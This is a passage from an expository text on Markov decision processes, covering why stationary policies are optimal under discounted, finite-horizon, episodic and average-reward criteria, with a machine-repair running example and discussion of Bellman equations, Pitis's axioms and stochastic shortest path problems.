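| 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
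| 6/7 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 40 | 43.1 |

In Worn, the repair policy's value minus the run policy's is

(10.5γ − 9) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ/2)).

The denominator is positive, so the better policy changes where 10.5γ = 9, at γ = 6/7 ≈ 0.857. Below 6/7, the owner is too impatient to give up 9 now (the difference between 4 and −5) for a machine that will earn more later. The better policy changes at the same γ in Good, because G rises with W. The repair policy remains better for every γ between 6/7 and 1. Blackwell used policies that remain best for every γ close enough to 1 to define optimality without discounting.

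We can check the derivation at γ = 0.9 on four histories that end in Worn. The last two columns give each policy's conditional value, including the reward already received.

| History | Reward received | Repair policy | Run policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Worn) | 0 | 43.1 | 40.0 |
| (Good, run, Worn) | 10 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| (Good, run, Good, run, Worn) | 19 | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| (Worn, repair, Good, run, Worn) | 4 | 38.9 | 36.4 |

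The gap between the policies shrinks from 3.1 to 2.8 to 2.5 as t goes from 0 to 2, but repairing is always better. In the last history, which already contains a repair, the owner who made the promise to the accountant would choose differently, whereas an owner who maximises discounted reward repairs again.

### The equation for the best value

Comparing policies one by one is practical with two of them but not with millions. The Bellman optimality equation avoids this by describing the best value directly:

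V(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation and inside a maximum, so it is not obvious that the equation has exactly one solution. The standard proof treats the right-hand side as an operation B that takes any list of values v, one for each state, and returns a new list Bv. A solution is a list that B leaves unchanged.

The main step is to show that B brings any two lists closer together. Suppose the lists u and v differ by at most d in every state.

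1. For each action, Σ T(s′ | s, a)u(s′) and Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) are averages with the same weights, so they differ by at most d. After multiplication by γ they differ by at most γd.
2. The reward R(s, a) is the same in both cases, so the brackets also differ by at most γd.
3. If no bracket changes by more than γd, neither does the largest one. Hence Bu and Bv differ by at most γd in every state.

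Two different solutions a distance d apart would also have to be at most γd apart, which is impossible when γ < 1, so there is at most one solution. If we apply B repeatedly to any starting list, each change is at most γ times as large as the one before, so the lists converge. B leaves their limit unchanged, so the limit is the solution. B is a contraction, and the general result is the Banach fixed-point theorem. The same argument without the maximum shows that the Bellman equation for a single policy has exactly one solution.

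Applying B repeatedly is also an algorithm, called value iteration. For the machine at γ = 0.9, starting from zero in both states, the first round gives 10 for Good and 4 for Worn, and the second gives 16.3 and 7.6. The values converge to 53.4 and 43.1. The error starts at 53.4 and falls by at least a tenth each round, so it is below 0.3 after 50 rounds. At γ = 0.5, six rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.3. Most algorithms for discounted MDPs slow down in this way as γ approaches 1, and Grand-Clément gives 1/(1 − γ) as the usual scale of the slowdown.

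### A stationary policy that is optimal from every state

Let V* be the solution of the optimality equation, and let π be a policy that chooses, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. This π is stationary and deterministic, and the proof that no policy achieves a higher expected discounted reward has two parts.

First, π achieves V*. Since its actions attain the maximum, V* satisfies the Bellman equation for π. That equation has only one solution, V^π, so V^π = V*.

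Second, no policy achieves more than V* from any state, even if it is randomized and uses the whole history. Let Π be any policy, and imagine that the agent follows it for one step from s_t and then stops, receiving V*(s_{t+1}) in place of all later rewards. The expected result is an average, over the actions Π might choose, of the brackets in the optimality equation. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the result is at most V*(s_t). Applying this at each of the first n steps gives

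E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^{n−1}R(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n V*(s_n)] ≤ V*(s₀).

As n grows, the term with γ^n goes to zero and the rest becomes V^Π(s₀). Hence V^Π(s₀) ≤ V*(s₀) = V^π(s₀).

Because π is at least as good as Π from every state, it is also at least as good on average over any initial distribution. At γ = 0.9, the buyer of a used machine that is Worn with probability 0.3 should follow the same policy as the owner of a new one. For the buyer, the repair policy is worth 0.7 · 53.4 + 0.3 · 43.1 = 50.3, and the run policy is worth 47.6.

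When two actions tie, as running and repairing do at γ = 6/7, policies that use the time or the history can be as good as π, but never better.

Grand-Clément gives another explanation of why memory does not help, based on how often a policy uses each action. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at time t counts as γ^t. A policy's discounted value is the sum of μ(s, a)R(s, a) over all state-action pairs. For any policy and initial distribution, there is a stationary policy with the same μ. In each state s, it chooses action a with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_b μ(s, b).

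Suppose that whenever the machine becomes Worn, the owner runs it for one step and repairs it at the next. At γ = 0.9, each repair counts 0.9 times as much as the run before it. The equivalent stationary policy repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, at every step. Starting from a machine that has just become Worn, both policies have value 42.2. The frequencies depend on where the process starts, so this argument alone does not yield one policy that is best from every state, but the Bellman equation does.

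A policy can be optimal from one starting state without being optimal from all of them, as a delivery example from Dolgov and Durfee shows. An agent with γ = 0.9 delivers furniture or appliances, and appliances pay more but wear out the vehicle. The best policy is to deliver appliances in the first year, service the vehicle in the second, and repair it if it ever breaks. An agent that starts with a working vehicle and follows this policy never has a breakdown. It would do equally well with a policy that left a broken vehicle by the roadside forever, but that policy is not optimal if the vehicle starts out broken.

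Such errors in unvisited states can become costly when someone combines policies. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in s₀ and tries to reach a good final state rather than a bad one:

- Action 1 leads from s₀ to s₁, from s₁ to the good state, and from s₂ to the bad one.
- Action 2 leads from s₀ to s₂, from s₂ to the good state, and from s₁ to the bad one.

Always taking action 1 is optimal from s₀, and so is always taking action 2, but an agent that tosses a fair coin between them in every state ends up in the bad state half the time. If two policies are optimal from every state, mixing them is also optimal, because both choose only the best actions in each state.

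With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, if there is a single state and action n gives reward 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, every policy can be improved. For any ε > 0, though, some stationary policy comes within ε of the optimal value. Such a policy can choose, in each state, any action whose immediate reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state is within ε(1 − γ) of the supremum over actions. Its total loss is then at most ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

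*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) extends this result to continuous states, such as a stock level or a price. This is harder because expectations are defined only for sufficiently regular (measurable) functions, and taking the best action in each state can turn a measurable function into one that isn't. Light assumes that B preserves some suitable class of functions and that a measurable, nearly best choice of actions always exists. Both conditions hold automatically when there are finitely or countably many states and rewards are bounded.

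### Delaying an optimal policy

The proof from the Bellman equation relies on rewards and a discount factor. Pitis derives a stationary optimal policy from axioms about preferences, without using either. A policy is a sequence Π = (π₀, π₁, π₂, …), where π_k is the rule for step k and may depend on what has happened since the start. Π is optimal if, from every state, the agent likes it at least as much as any other policy.

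Pitis's Lemma 1 states that if Π is optimal, so is the policy (π₀, π₀, π₁, π₂, …), which uses π₀ for one step and then starts Π from the beginning. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent takes the action that π₀ prescribes in s and arrives in z. Since Π is optimal from z, starting Π afresh is at least as good as carrying on with π₁, π₂ and so on.
2. This is true for every z that could follow, so under expected utility it is also true of the lottery over next states.
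3. By dynamic consistency, the agent ranks the two plans the same way before it acts. From s, the delayed policy is therefore at least as good as Π.

Step 1 relies on stationary preferences because Π was optimal at the start of the process, and the agent must judge it by the same standard when it reaches z one step later.

Since the delayed policy is optimal, we can apply the lemma again. After n rounds we have a policy that uses π₀ for n steps before starting Π and is at least as good as Π. But no finite number of rounds produces the stationary policy that uses π₀ forever.

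To show that using π₀ forever is optimal, Pitis assumes *horizon continuity*. Let Π_nΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω from then on. The axiom states that, for every state s, the utility of (s, Π_nΩ) converges to the utility of (s, Π) as n grows, so a switch in the distant future makes almost no difference. Here, the policies that use π₀ for n steps and then the optimal policy Π all have at least the utility of Π, and their utilities converge to that of using π₀ forever. The limit therefore cannot be lower than Π's utility, so the stationary policy is optimal. This proves Theorem 2, which states that if there is an optimal policy, there is an optimal stationary policy. Without horizon continuity, an endless delay could be ruinous even if every finite delay were harmless, as can happen when an agent adds up rewards without discounting.

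Theorem 2 assumes that an optimal policy exists, so it does not apply when action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, because then no policy is optimal. The Bellman argument constructs an optimal policy, but only for discounted rewards.

### Discounted values satisfy the axioms

The result mentioned earlier, that discounted values satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms, is his Theorem 5. We can check it axiom by axiom:

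- *Axioms 1 to 4*, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, hold because the agent ranks lotteries over prospects by expected value, with V^Π(s) as the utility of (s, Π).
- *Axiom 5* requires indifference between two policies that generate the same process from s, even if they would act differently in situations that never arise. Identical processes have identical expected rewards.
- *Axiom 6* is dynamic consistency. Taking action a and then following Π is worth R(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of Π from the next state. For a fixed action, a higher expected value after the action means a higher value before it.
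- *Axiom 7* is horizon continuity. Π_nΩ and Π agree for n steps, and after that their values can differ by at most γ^n(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. This bound goes to zero.

The machine example illustrates horizon continuity. At γ = 0.9, an owner who runs a Worn machine for n steps before adopting the repair policy gets 40 + 3.1 · 0.9^n. This value falls from 43.1 with no delay to 41.1 with a delay of ten steps, and approaches 40, the value of never repairing, as n grows.

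Axiom 6, which Pitis calls obvious, holds only if γ is positive, but his definition of an MDP also allows γ = 0. In that case, all plans that begin with the same action are worth R(s, a) before the agent acts, so the agent is indifferent between them. Once it has acted, the value function ranks those plans by their next reward, so the agent is no longer indifferent. Theorem 5 therefore holds for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1.

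### States the agent cannot tell apart

The policy π chooses a best action for each state separately, which is possible only if the agent can see which state it is in. If two states look the same, the agent must act the same way in both until it observes something that lets it tell them apart. The best choice then depends on how likely each state is, which at the start is given by the initial distribution.

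Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look identical to the agent. Taking action A in the first state or action B in the second gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. Taking the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could see the state would collect R at every step.

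Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let p be the probability that the agent starts in the first state. Taking A puts the agent in the second state wherever it starts, so it then knows its state and can collect 1 at every later step by alternating B and A. Starting with A therefore gives a discounted return of 10 if the agent starts in the first state and −1 + 9 = 8 if it starts in the second, or 8 + 2p on average. Starting with B gives 10 − 2p on average. The agent should start with A if p is above 1/2 and with B if p is below 1/2.

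The agent's preferences are still stationary here. Its ranking of prospects from each of the two states stays the same over time, but it does not know which ranking applies. The threshold arises for the same reason as the 4/7 in the earlier example with two policies and two disconnected states.

An agent without memory does much worse, because it cannot alternate. If it always takes A, it gets at best a reward of 1 once and then −1 forever, for a total discounted reward of −8. Tossing a fair coin at every step has an expected value of 0. The best memoryless policy can therefore be randomized, which is never necessary when the agent sees the state. Singh and colleagues also construct a problem with four states and three observations in which the agent's choice of action matters for only one of the observations. Making A more likely there raises the value of one observation and lowers the value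 of another, so no stationary policy is best for all observations.

For this reason, *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines a policy's performance relative to a given initial distribution. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent sees only signals about the state. The Bellman equations hold again if the agent acts on a summary of its observations that is sufficient to predict both the next reward and the next summary. One such summary is the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state.

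*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the result as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, and no algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every such problem, whereas an ordinary finite MDP can be solved in polynomial time. But a rule that maps beliefs to actions can again be optimal from every starting point. In the two-state example, the rule is to take A when the first state is more likely than not and B otherwise. The initial distribution affects the first action only by setting the first belief.

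## Finite horizons and undiscounted totals

Without discounting, the total reward of a process that runs forever is often infinite. Both of the machine owner's policies earn an infinite total, so they cannot be ranked by total reward. The total is useful for processes that end, either at a fixed step or when they reach a final state.

### A fixed last step

Suppose the owner will scrap the machine after N steps and wants the highest expected total reward until then. After a history y that ends in state s at time t, there are k = N − t steps left. The conditional value of a policy Π is

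C(y) + V_k^Π(s),

where C(y) is now the undiscounted reward received so far and V_k^Π(s) is the expected total reward of Π over k steps from s. As with discounting, C(y) is the same for every policy and cancels. Two histories of the same length that end in the same state therefore lead to the same ranking. Histories of different lengths may not, because they leave different numbers of steps.

Backward induction finds the best action by starting from the end. With no steps left, every state has value 0. The best value with k steps left then follows from the best values with k − 1:

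V_k(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)].

The table applies this to the machine. The columns for Worn assume that the owner acts optimally after the first action.

| Steps left | Best value in Good | Running in Worn | Repairing in Worn | Best action in Worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | Run |
| 2 | 17 | 8 | 5 | Run |
| 3 | 22.5 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 4 | 27.25 | 16 | 17.5 | Repair |
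| 5 | 32.4 | 21.5 | 22.25 | Repair |

A repair earns 9 less than running at that step, so it is optimal only if a Good machine is worth at least 9 more than a Worn one over the remaining steps. This difference in value is 6 with one step left, 9 with two and 10.5 with three. From there, each additional step changes a difference of d to 15 − d/2, which stays above 9, so repairing is best whenever four or more steps are left.

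Suppose N = 4, and compare three histories that end in Worn:

- After (Worn), four steps are left. Repairing is worth 17.5 and running 16.
- After (Good, run, Good, run, Worn), two steps are left and the owner has received 20. Running is worth 28 and repairing 25.
- After (Worn, repair, Good, run, Worn), two steps are left and the owner has received 5. Running is worth 13 and repairing 10.

The last two histories have little in common, but running is better by 3 after both. The owner's preferences do not depend on history, but they do depend on the time, so they are not stationary. They are still dynamically consistent, since the owner plans from the outset not to repair a machine that is Worn with two steps left.

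Restarting the evaluation at every step would hide the dependence on time. An owner who always looked four steps ahead would always repair a Worn machine, even just before scrapping it. One who always looked two steps ahead would never repair it, and would earn 40 over ten steps starting from Worn, while the best policy earns 47.3 on average.

Ross's *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (1972) gives an example in which the best bet depends on how many more games the gambler needs to play. A gambler has $2, can bet any whole number of dollars up to the current fortune, and wins each bet with probability 0.1. The goal is to play at least five games before going broke. Betting $1 every time succeeds with probability 0.044. Betting $2 first and $1 from then on succeeds with probability 0.1, since a win brings the fortune to $4, enough for four more games. But a gambler with $2 who needs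 only two more games should bet $1 each time, which is certain to succeed.

In such problems, the agent can do as well as possible with a Markov policy, which uses the state and the time but not the rest of the history. Blackwell considered the underlying question in a 1964 paper (abstract in Celebratio Mathematica). Someone observes a pair (x, y) and chooses an action a, and the income depends on y and a but not on x. Letting a depend on x can sometimes help in one formulation, but Blackwell showed that it cannot help if the pair comes from a known probability distribution. In a decision process, x is the earlier history and y is the current state, and the initial distribution and the policy determine how likely each pair is.

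### The clock as part of the state

The dependence on time disappears if the state includes the number of steps left. The new states are pairs such as (Worn, 4). Each action has its usual reward and effect on the machine, and also lowers the count by 1. When the count reaches 0, the process enters a final state and earns nothing more.

With N = 4, this gives eight pairs and a final state. The states (Worn, 4) and (Worn, 2) are now different, so stationary preferences allow the owner to repair in one and run in the other. After every history that ends in (Worn, 2), two steps remain and the ranking is the same. The best policy is also stationary in the new process, though only the description of the behaviour has changed. The drawback is that the state space is about N times as large.

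### Episodes

Many tasks end when a certain event occurs, such as a player winning a game or a delivery van arriving. One run of such a task is an *episode*. To model it, we add an *absorbing* state, which the process never leaves and where it receives no reward. The criterion is the expected undiscounted total reward.

After a history y that ends in s, a policy Π has conditional value C(y) + V^Π(s), where V^Π(s) is its expected total from s onwards. The past again adds only a constant. Since there is no deadline, the number of steps taken doesn't matter either, so preferences are stationary. For example, to maximise the expected number of games before going broke, Ross's gambler should bet $1 every time, however many games have passed. Starting with $2, this gives an average of 2.5 games, compared with 1.5 for betting both dollars first.

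The argument works only if the totals exist. If a policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on forever, its running total alternates between 1 and 0, so it has no limit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who show that additive rewards satisfy their memorylessness axiom, therefore assume that every policy's total converges before they look for an optimal policy.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

A discount factor γ has the same effect on expected totals as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step, so we can turn any discounted problem into an episodic one with the same values. If the original process already ended with probability q after some transition, the new probability of ending there is 1 − γ(1 − q), because the process continues only if neither the original ending nor the added one occurs. With q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.28.

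A discount can be treated as a constant chance that the process ends at each step. A deadline differs only in that this chance is 0 until the last step and 1 after it, so the current time step matters.

The discounted and episodic versions of a problem agree only in expectation. At γ = 0.9, running a Worn machine forever gives a discounted total of exactly 40. In the episodic version, the total is 4 with probability 0.1, 8 with probability 0.09, and so on. Its mean is also 40, but its standard deviation is about 38, so an owner who dislikes risk would not regard the two versions as equivalent.

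### Staying or leaving

An undiscounted episodic task can violate horizon continuity, although Pitis states that such tasks satisfy all seven of his axioms and calls this one obvious for them. One example is a task with one non-terminal state, where the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. Leaving is worth 1 whether the agent does it at once or after any finite number of steps, but staying forever is worth 0.

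Horizon continuity requires the value of staying n steps and then leaving to approach the value of staying forever as n grows. It stays at 1 instead. The proof that an optimal policy can be made stationary then fails at its last step:

1. "Stay once, then leave" is optimal, because no policy earns more than 1.
2. Delaying it by repeating its first action gives "stay twice, then leave", which is also optimal. The same is true after any finite number of delays.
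3. Repeating the first action forever means never leaving, which earns 0.

The theorem's conclusion is still true here, since leaving at once is stationary and optimal. But repeating the first action of an arbitrary optimal policy does not always produce that policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's proof that some optimal policy is memoryless has the same gap, because it also uses the first action of an optimal policy in each state. Their assumption that every policy's value exists does not rule out this example.

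*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) analyses this example in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. Every number from 1 upwards solves the optimality equation, V = max(V, 1). Value iteration reaches the correct answer if it starts at 1 or below, but stays at 5 if it starts there. Even if the agent knows that the best value is 1, it cannot tell from the equation that it should leave, because staying for a reward of 0 and keeping a future value of 1 looks equally good.

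Discounting removes the problem. Staying n steps and then leaving is worth γ^n, which goes to 0 as n grows, matching the value of staying forever. "Stay once, then leave" is worth only γ, so it is no longer optimal.

### Proper policies

Pitis's claim is correct if "episodic" means that every policy eventually ends the episode. Many tasks that people call episodic do not meet this condition. For example, an agent in a maze can usually walk in circles. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a stationary policy *proper* if it reaches the final state with probability 1 from every starting state, and *improper* otherwise, so leaving is proper and staying is not. They trace the idea to Eaton and Zadeh's 1962 work on intercepting a randomly moving target, where the state consisted of the pursuer's and target's positions.

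Suppose there are finitely many states and actions and every stationary policy is proper. Then the expected number of steps before the process ends, starting from s, has a finite maximum w(s) over all policies. The probability that the process is still running after n steps is at most w(s)/n. Two policies that agree for the first n steps can differ in value only if the process lasts longer than that, so the difference between their values goes to 0 as n grows, which is horizon continuity.

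The same quantity also restores the contraction argument for the optimality equation. Taking any action uses up one step, so the expected value of w at the next state is at most w(s) − 1. This is at most β · w(s), where β = 1 − 1/w_max and w_max is the largest value of w. If two lists of values differ by at most d · w(s) in each state s, then after one round of value iteration they differ by at most βd · w(s), so β acts as a discount factor. For a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, w is 1/(1 − γ) everywhere and β equals γ. As *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) points out, the standard convergence results for discounted problems are therefore a special case. Finite-horizon problems are also a special case, because if the state includes the time step, every policy ends by the horizon.

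If some policies are improper, another remedy is to make them expensive. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one policy is proper and that every improper stationary policy has infinite cost from at least one state. With finitely many states and actions, they prove that:

- the optimality equation has exactly one solution,
- value iteration converges to it from any starting list,
- a stationary policy is optimal if and only if its actions attain the optimum in that equation, and
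- some optimal policy is stationary and proper.

In the example, giving the agent a reward of −1 for each step it stays makes "stay n steps, then leave" worth 1 − n. Leaving at once is then the only optimal policy. However, staying forever is worth −∞, whereas the expected utility theorem assigns a finite utility to every prospect. The penalty therefore gives a stationary optimal policy without satisfying all of Pitis's axioms.

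The contraction can also fail in these problems. If staying costs 1 and leaving costs 2, value iteration replaces an estimated cost x with min(1 + x, 2). Starting from x = −100, the estimate rises by 1 per round and takes 102 rounds to reach 2.

Giving every step a positive minimum cost ensures that improper policies have infinite cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) does this, and *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) adds a small amount to the costs for the same purpose. Bertsekas and Yu show that if the original optimal cost is finite, the new optimal cost approaches the lowest cost that proper policies can achieve as the added amount shrinks to 0.

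That may not be the lowest cost overall. Suppose leaving costs 1 and staying is free. Staying forever is best, with a cost of 0, but any positive charge per step makes leaving best. Such a charge is harmless if the agent has to finish anyway. In that case, the modeller can also exclude improper policies. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) takes this approach and, if a proper policy exists and no cycle has negative total cost, finds an optimal proper policy that is stationary and deterministic. The loop in the original example has cost 0, so it meets the condition on cycles.

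### Rewards of one sign

Two classical results concern problems where all rewards have the same sign. In *positive* dynamic programming, where no reward is below 0, Blackwell proved that a policy is optimal if and only if its value function solves the optimality equation. In *negative* dynamic programming, where no reward is above 0, Ralph Strauch proved that a policy is optimal if it always chooses actions that attain the maximum in that equation, evaluated at the optimal value function V*.

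Neither test works in general for rewards of the other sign. The table shows the results of both tests for staying forever and for leaving at once, first when leaving earns 1 and then when it costs 1.

| | Leaving earns 1 | Leaving costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best value V* | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | Leave | Stay |
| Optimality equation | V = max(V, 1) | V = max(V, −1) |
| Policies whose own value solves it | Leave | Stay and leave |
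| Policies whose action attains the maximum, given V* | Stay and leave | Stay |

Ross's short proofs show where the sign of the rewards matters. In the positive case, suppose the value function of a policy f solves the optimality equation. Then following f from the start is at least as good as following any other policy for n steps and then switching to f. Since f earns at least 0 after the switch, the value of following f from the start is at least the other policy's n-step reward. Letting n grow shows that f is optimal. If rewards can be negative, the total after the switch may be a loss, so it can't be dropped from the inequality.

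In the negative case, suppose f always attains the maximum. Following f for n steps and then switching to a nearly optimal policy is nearly optimal. The rewards after the switch are at most 0, so f's total reward over the first n steps is at most slightly below the optimal total. With positive rewards, however, all the reward may come after the switch, as it does when f always stays.

Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, allows rewards of both signs, as long as the absolute values of each policy's rewards have a finite expected sum. An optimal policy has to meet two conditions:

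- It is *conserving*, meaning that its actions always attain the maximum in the optimality equation, given V*.
- It is *equalizing*, meaning that the expected V* of the state it has reached goes to 0 over time.

A policy is optimal if it is both conserving and equalizing. A conserving policy never gives up reward the agent could still earn, and an equalizing policy does not postpone that reward forever. When leaving earns 1, always staying is conserving but not equalizing, because the reward of 1 remains available but is never collected. Staying once and then leaving satisfies both conditions.

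Hordijk also proves that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal, and that an optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof does not need horizon continuity, so it covers the stay-or-leave example. Blackwell had proved the first result for positive problems with countably many states. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, extended it to more general state spaces, where for any initial distribution some stationary policy is optimal from almost every starting state.

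If there are infinitely many actions and totals can be infinite, an optimal policy may exist even though no stationary policy is optimal. Bertsekas and Yu cite the classical blackmailer's problem. At each step, the blackmailer demands an amount u, which is above 0 and at most 1, and receives it. The victim then stops paying for good with probability u². Always demanding the same u earns u/u² = 1/u on average, which is finite but grows as u shrinks. A demand of 0.1 earns 10, and a demand of 0.01 earns 100. But if the blackmailer demands 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the victim never stops paying with probability 1/2, so the expected total is at least half of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. The blackmailer's preferences do not depend on past payments, which add the same constant to every option. Still, no policy that ignores the time can achieve this infinite total.

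## Average reward and its refinements

If the machine runs forever, both of the owner's policies earn an infinite total, but one earns it faster. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by this rate. The *gain* of a policy Π from a state s is

g^Π(s) = lim (1/T) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] as T → ∞,

where s₀ = s and the agent follows Π.

Under the run policy, the machine eventually becomes Worn and stays Worn, earning 4 at every step, so the gain is 4. Under the repair policy, the machine is Good two-thirds of the time in the long run, so the gain is (2/3) · 10 + (1/3) · (−5) = 5. An owner who maximises average reward therefore repairs, as does an owner with a discount factor above 6/7.

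### Why the past drops out

Suppose the agent has gone through a history y of length t, which ended in s and earned a total of C(y). If it follows Π from s, its average reward over the first T steps is

C(y)/T + ((T − t)/T) · (average reward over the T − t steps after y).

As T grows, the first term goes to 0 and the fraction (T − t)/T goes to 1, so the conditional value of Π is g^Π(s). Average-reward preferences are therefore stationary. Unlike with discounting, past rewards do not affect the conditional value, so conditional and restarted evaluation give the same values as well as the same ranking.

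### What the gain leaves out

For the same reason, rewards over any finite number of future steps do not affect the gain. An owner who runs a Worn machine for a million steps before adopting the repair policy has a gain of 5, the same as one who repairs at once. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe this as ignoring a policy's transient performance.

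A second difficulty is that the limit may not exist. Suppose the owner follows the repair policy for 1 step, the run policy for 2, the repair policy for 4, the run policy for 8, and so on. The average reward rises to about 4⅔ by the end of each long repair block and falls to about 4⅓ by the end of the next run block, so it never converges.

One remedy is to use the limit inferior (lim inf), the lowest value that a sequence keeps coming back to, which here is 4⅓. Past rewards still have no effect, but the result no longer behaves like an expected utility. A second policy with the two kinds of block swapped also has a lim inf of 4⅓. If the owner tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the two policies, the expected average approaches 4.5, because one policy's repair blocks coincide with the other's run blocks. A mixture of two equally good prospects is then better than either, which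 the independence axiom rules out. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only policies for which the long-run frequency of each state and action exists.

The gain can also depend on where the process starts. Suppose an agent in state A can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state B, which pays 1 per step forever. If the agent always stays, it never reaches B, so the gain is 0 from A and 1 from B. If it instead moves with some small probability ε at each step, it eventually reaches B, so the gain from A is 1 for every ε above 0 and drops to 0 at ε = 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps can make algorithms inefficient when they improve a policy by small adjustments.

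Many results exclude such splits by assuming that the process is *unichain*, meaning that under every stationary deterministic policy, there is only one set of states in which the process can end up circulating forever. The machine is unichain. That set contains only Worn under the run policy and both states under the repair policy. In a unichain process, a stationary policy has the same gain from every starting state. Checking whether a process is unichain is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Preferences are stationary with or without the unichain assumption, since the agent only compares policies that start from the same state.

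### Long-run frequencies

Average reward violates horizon continuity. In Worn, following the run policy for n steps and then the repair policy has a gain of 5 for every n, whereas following the run policy forever has a gain of 4. Pitis's proof that an optimal policy can be made stationary therefore fails at its last step, as it did in the stay-or-leave example.

A different proof counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, as we did for discounted rewards, but gives every step the same weight. The *occupancy measure* of a policy assigns to each pair (s, a) the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a:

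x(s, a) = lim (1/T) · Σ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first T steps. The gain is then Σ x(s, a)R(s, a), summed over all pairs.

The frequencies have to balance. Over any stretch of time, the number of times the agent enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one. In the long run, therefore,

Σ_a x(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′.

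For the machine, let x be the fraction of time in Good. Half of these steps lead back to Good, so repairs must supply the other half, which means that the frequency of repairs is x/2. The remaining fraction, 1 − 3x/2, is time spent running a Worn machine. It cannot be negative, so x is at most 2/3. The gain is

10x + 4(1 − 3x/2) − 5x/2 = 4 + 3x/2,

which is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 5. This is the repair policy. No policy has a higher gain, however much it remembers. The bound also applies to policies whose averages never settle, because over T steps their frequencies satisfy the balance equations with an error of at most 1/T.

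For unichain processes in general, Colaço Carr and colleagues collect the facts needed for the proof:

- Any non-negative numbers x(s, a) that sum to 1 and satisfy the balance equations are the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which chooses actions in each state in proportion to x(s, a), as in the discounted case.
- Every such occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of stationary deterministic policies.

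A weighted average of gains cannot exceed the largest gain, so some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. Maximising Σ x(s, a)R(s, a) subject to the balance equations is a linear program, so standard software can solve it.

For example, suppose an owner runs a newly Worn machine for one step and repairs it at the next. The owner then spends a quarter of the time running a Worn machine and a quarter repairing one. The stationary policy with the same frequencies runs or repairs the machine with equal probability whenever it is Worn. Both policies have a gain of 4.75.

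If the process is not unichain, stationary policies may not be able to match every set of frequencies. In the example with states A and B, suppose an agent tosses a coin once at the start to decide whether to stay in A forever or move to B. On average, it spends half its time in each state. A stationary policy cannot do this, since it either never leaves A or eventually leaves for good. Some stationary policy is still optimal in every finite MDP, but the proof uses Blackwell optimality.

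### Overtaking and bias

To distinguish between policies with the same gain, we can compare their running totals. Let u = (u₁, u₂, …) and v = (v₁, v₂, …) be the expected rewards that two policies generate from the same state, and let

D_T = (u₁ − v₁) + … + (u_T − v_T)

be the lead of u over v after T steps. Jonsson considers four criteria, which count u as at least as good as v under the following conditions:

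- *Average reward.* The lim inf of D_T/T is at least 0.
- *Overtaking.* The lim inf of D_T is at least 0, so any deficit eventually becomes negligible.
- *Average overtaking.* The lim inf of (D₁ + … + D_T)/T is at least 0, so u is not behind on average over time.
- *1-optimality*, or *bias optimality.* The discounted sum of the differences u_t − v_t has a lim inf of at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

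A fifth criterion, *Blackwell optimality*, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

All of these preferences are stationary. If two continuations follow the same history, their earlier rewards are equal and add only zeros to the sequence of differences. Under 1-optimality, a history of length t also multiplies the discounted sum of differences by γ^t, but this factor approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

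Jonsson illustrates the differences with a process in which the agent makes only one choice. One action gives a reward of 2 and the other a reward of c, after which the process alternates between rewards of 0 and 2. The two streams are

u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …).

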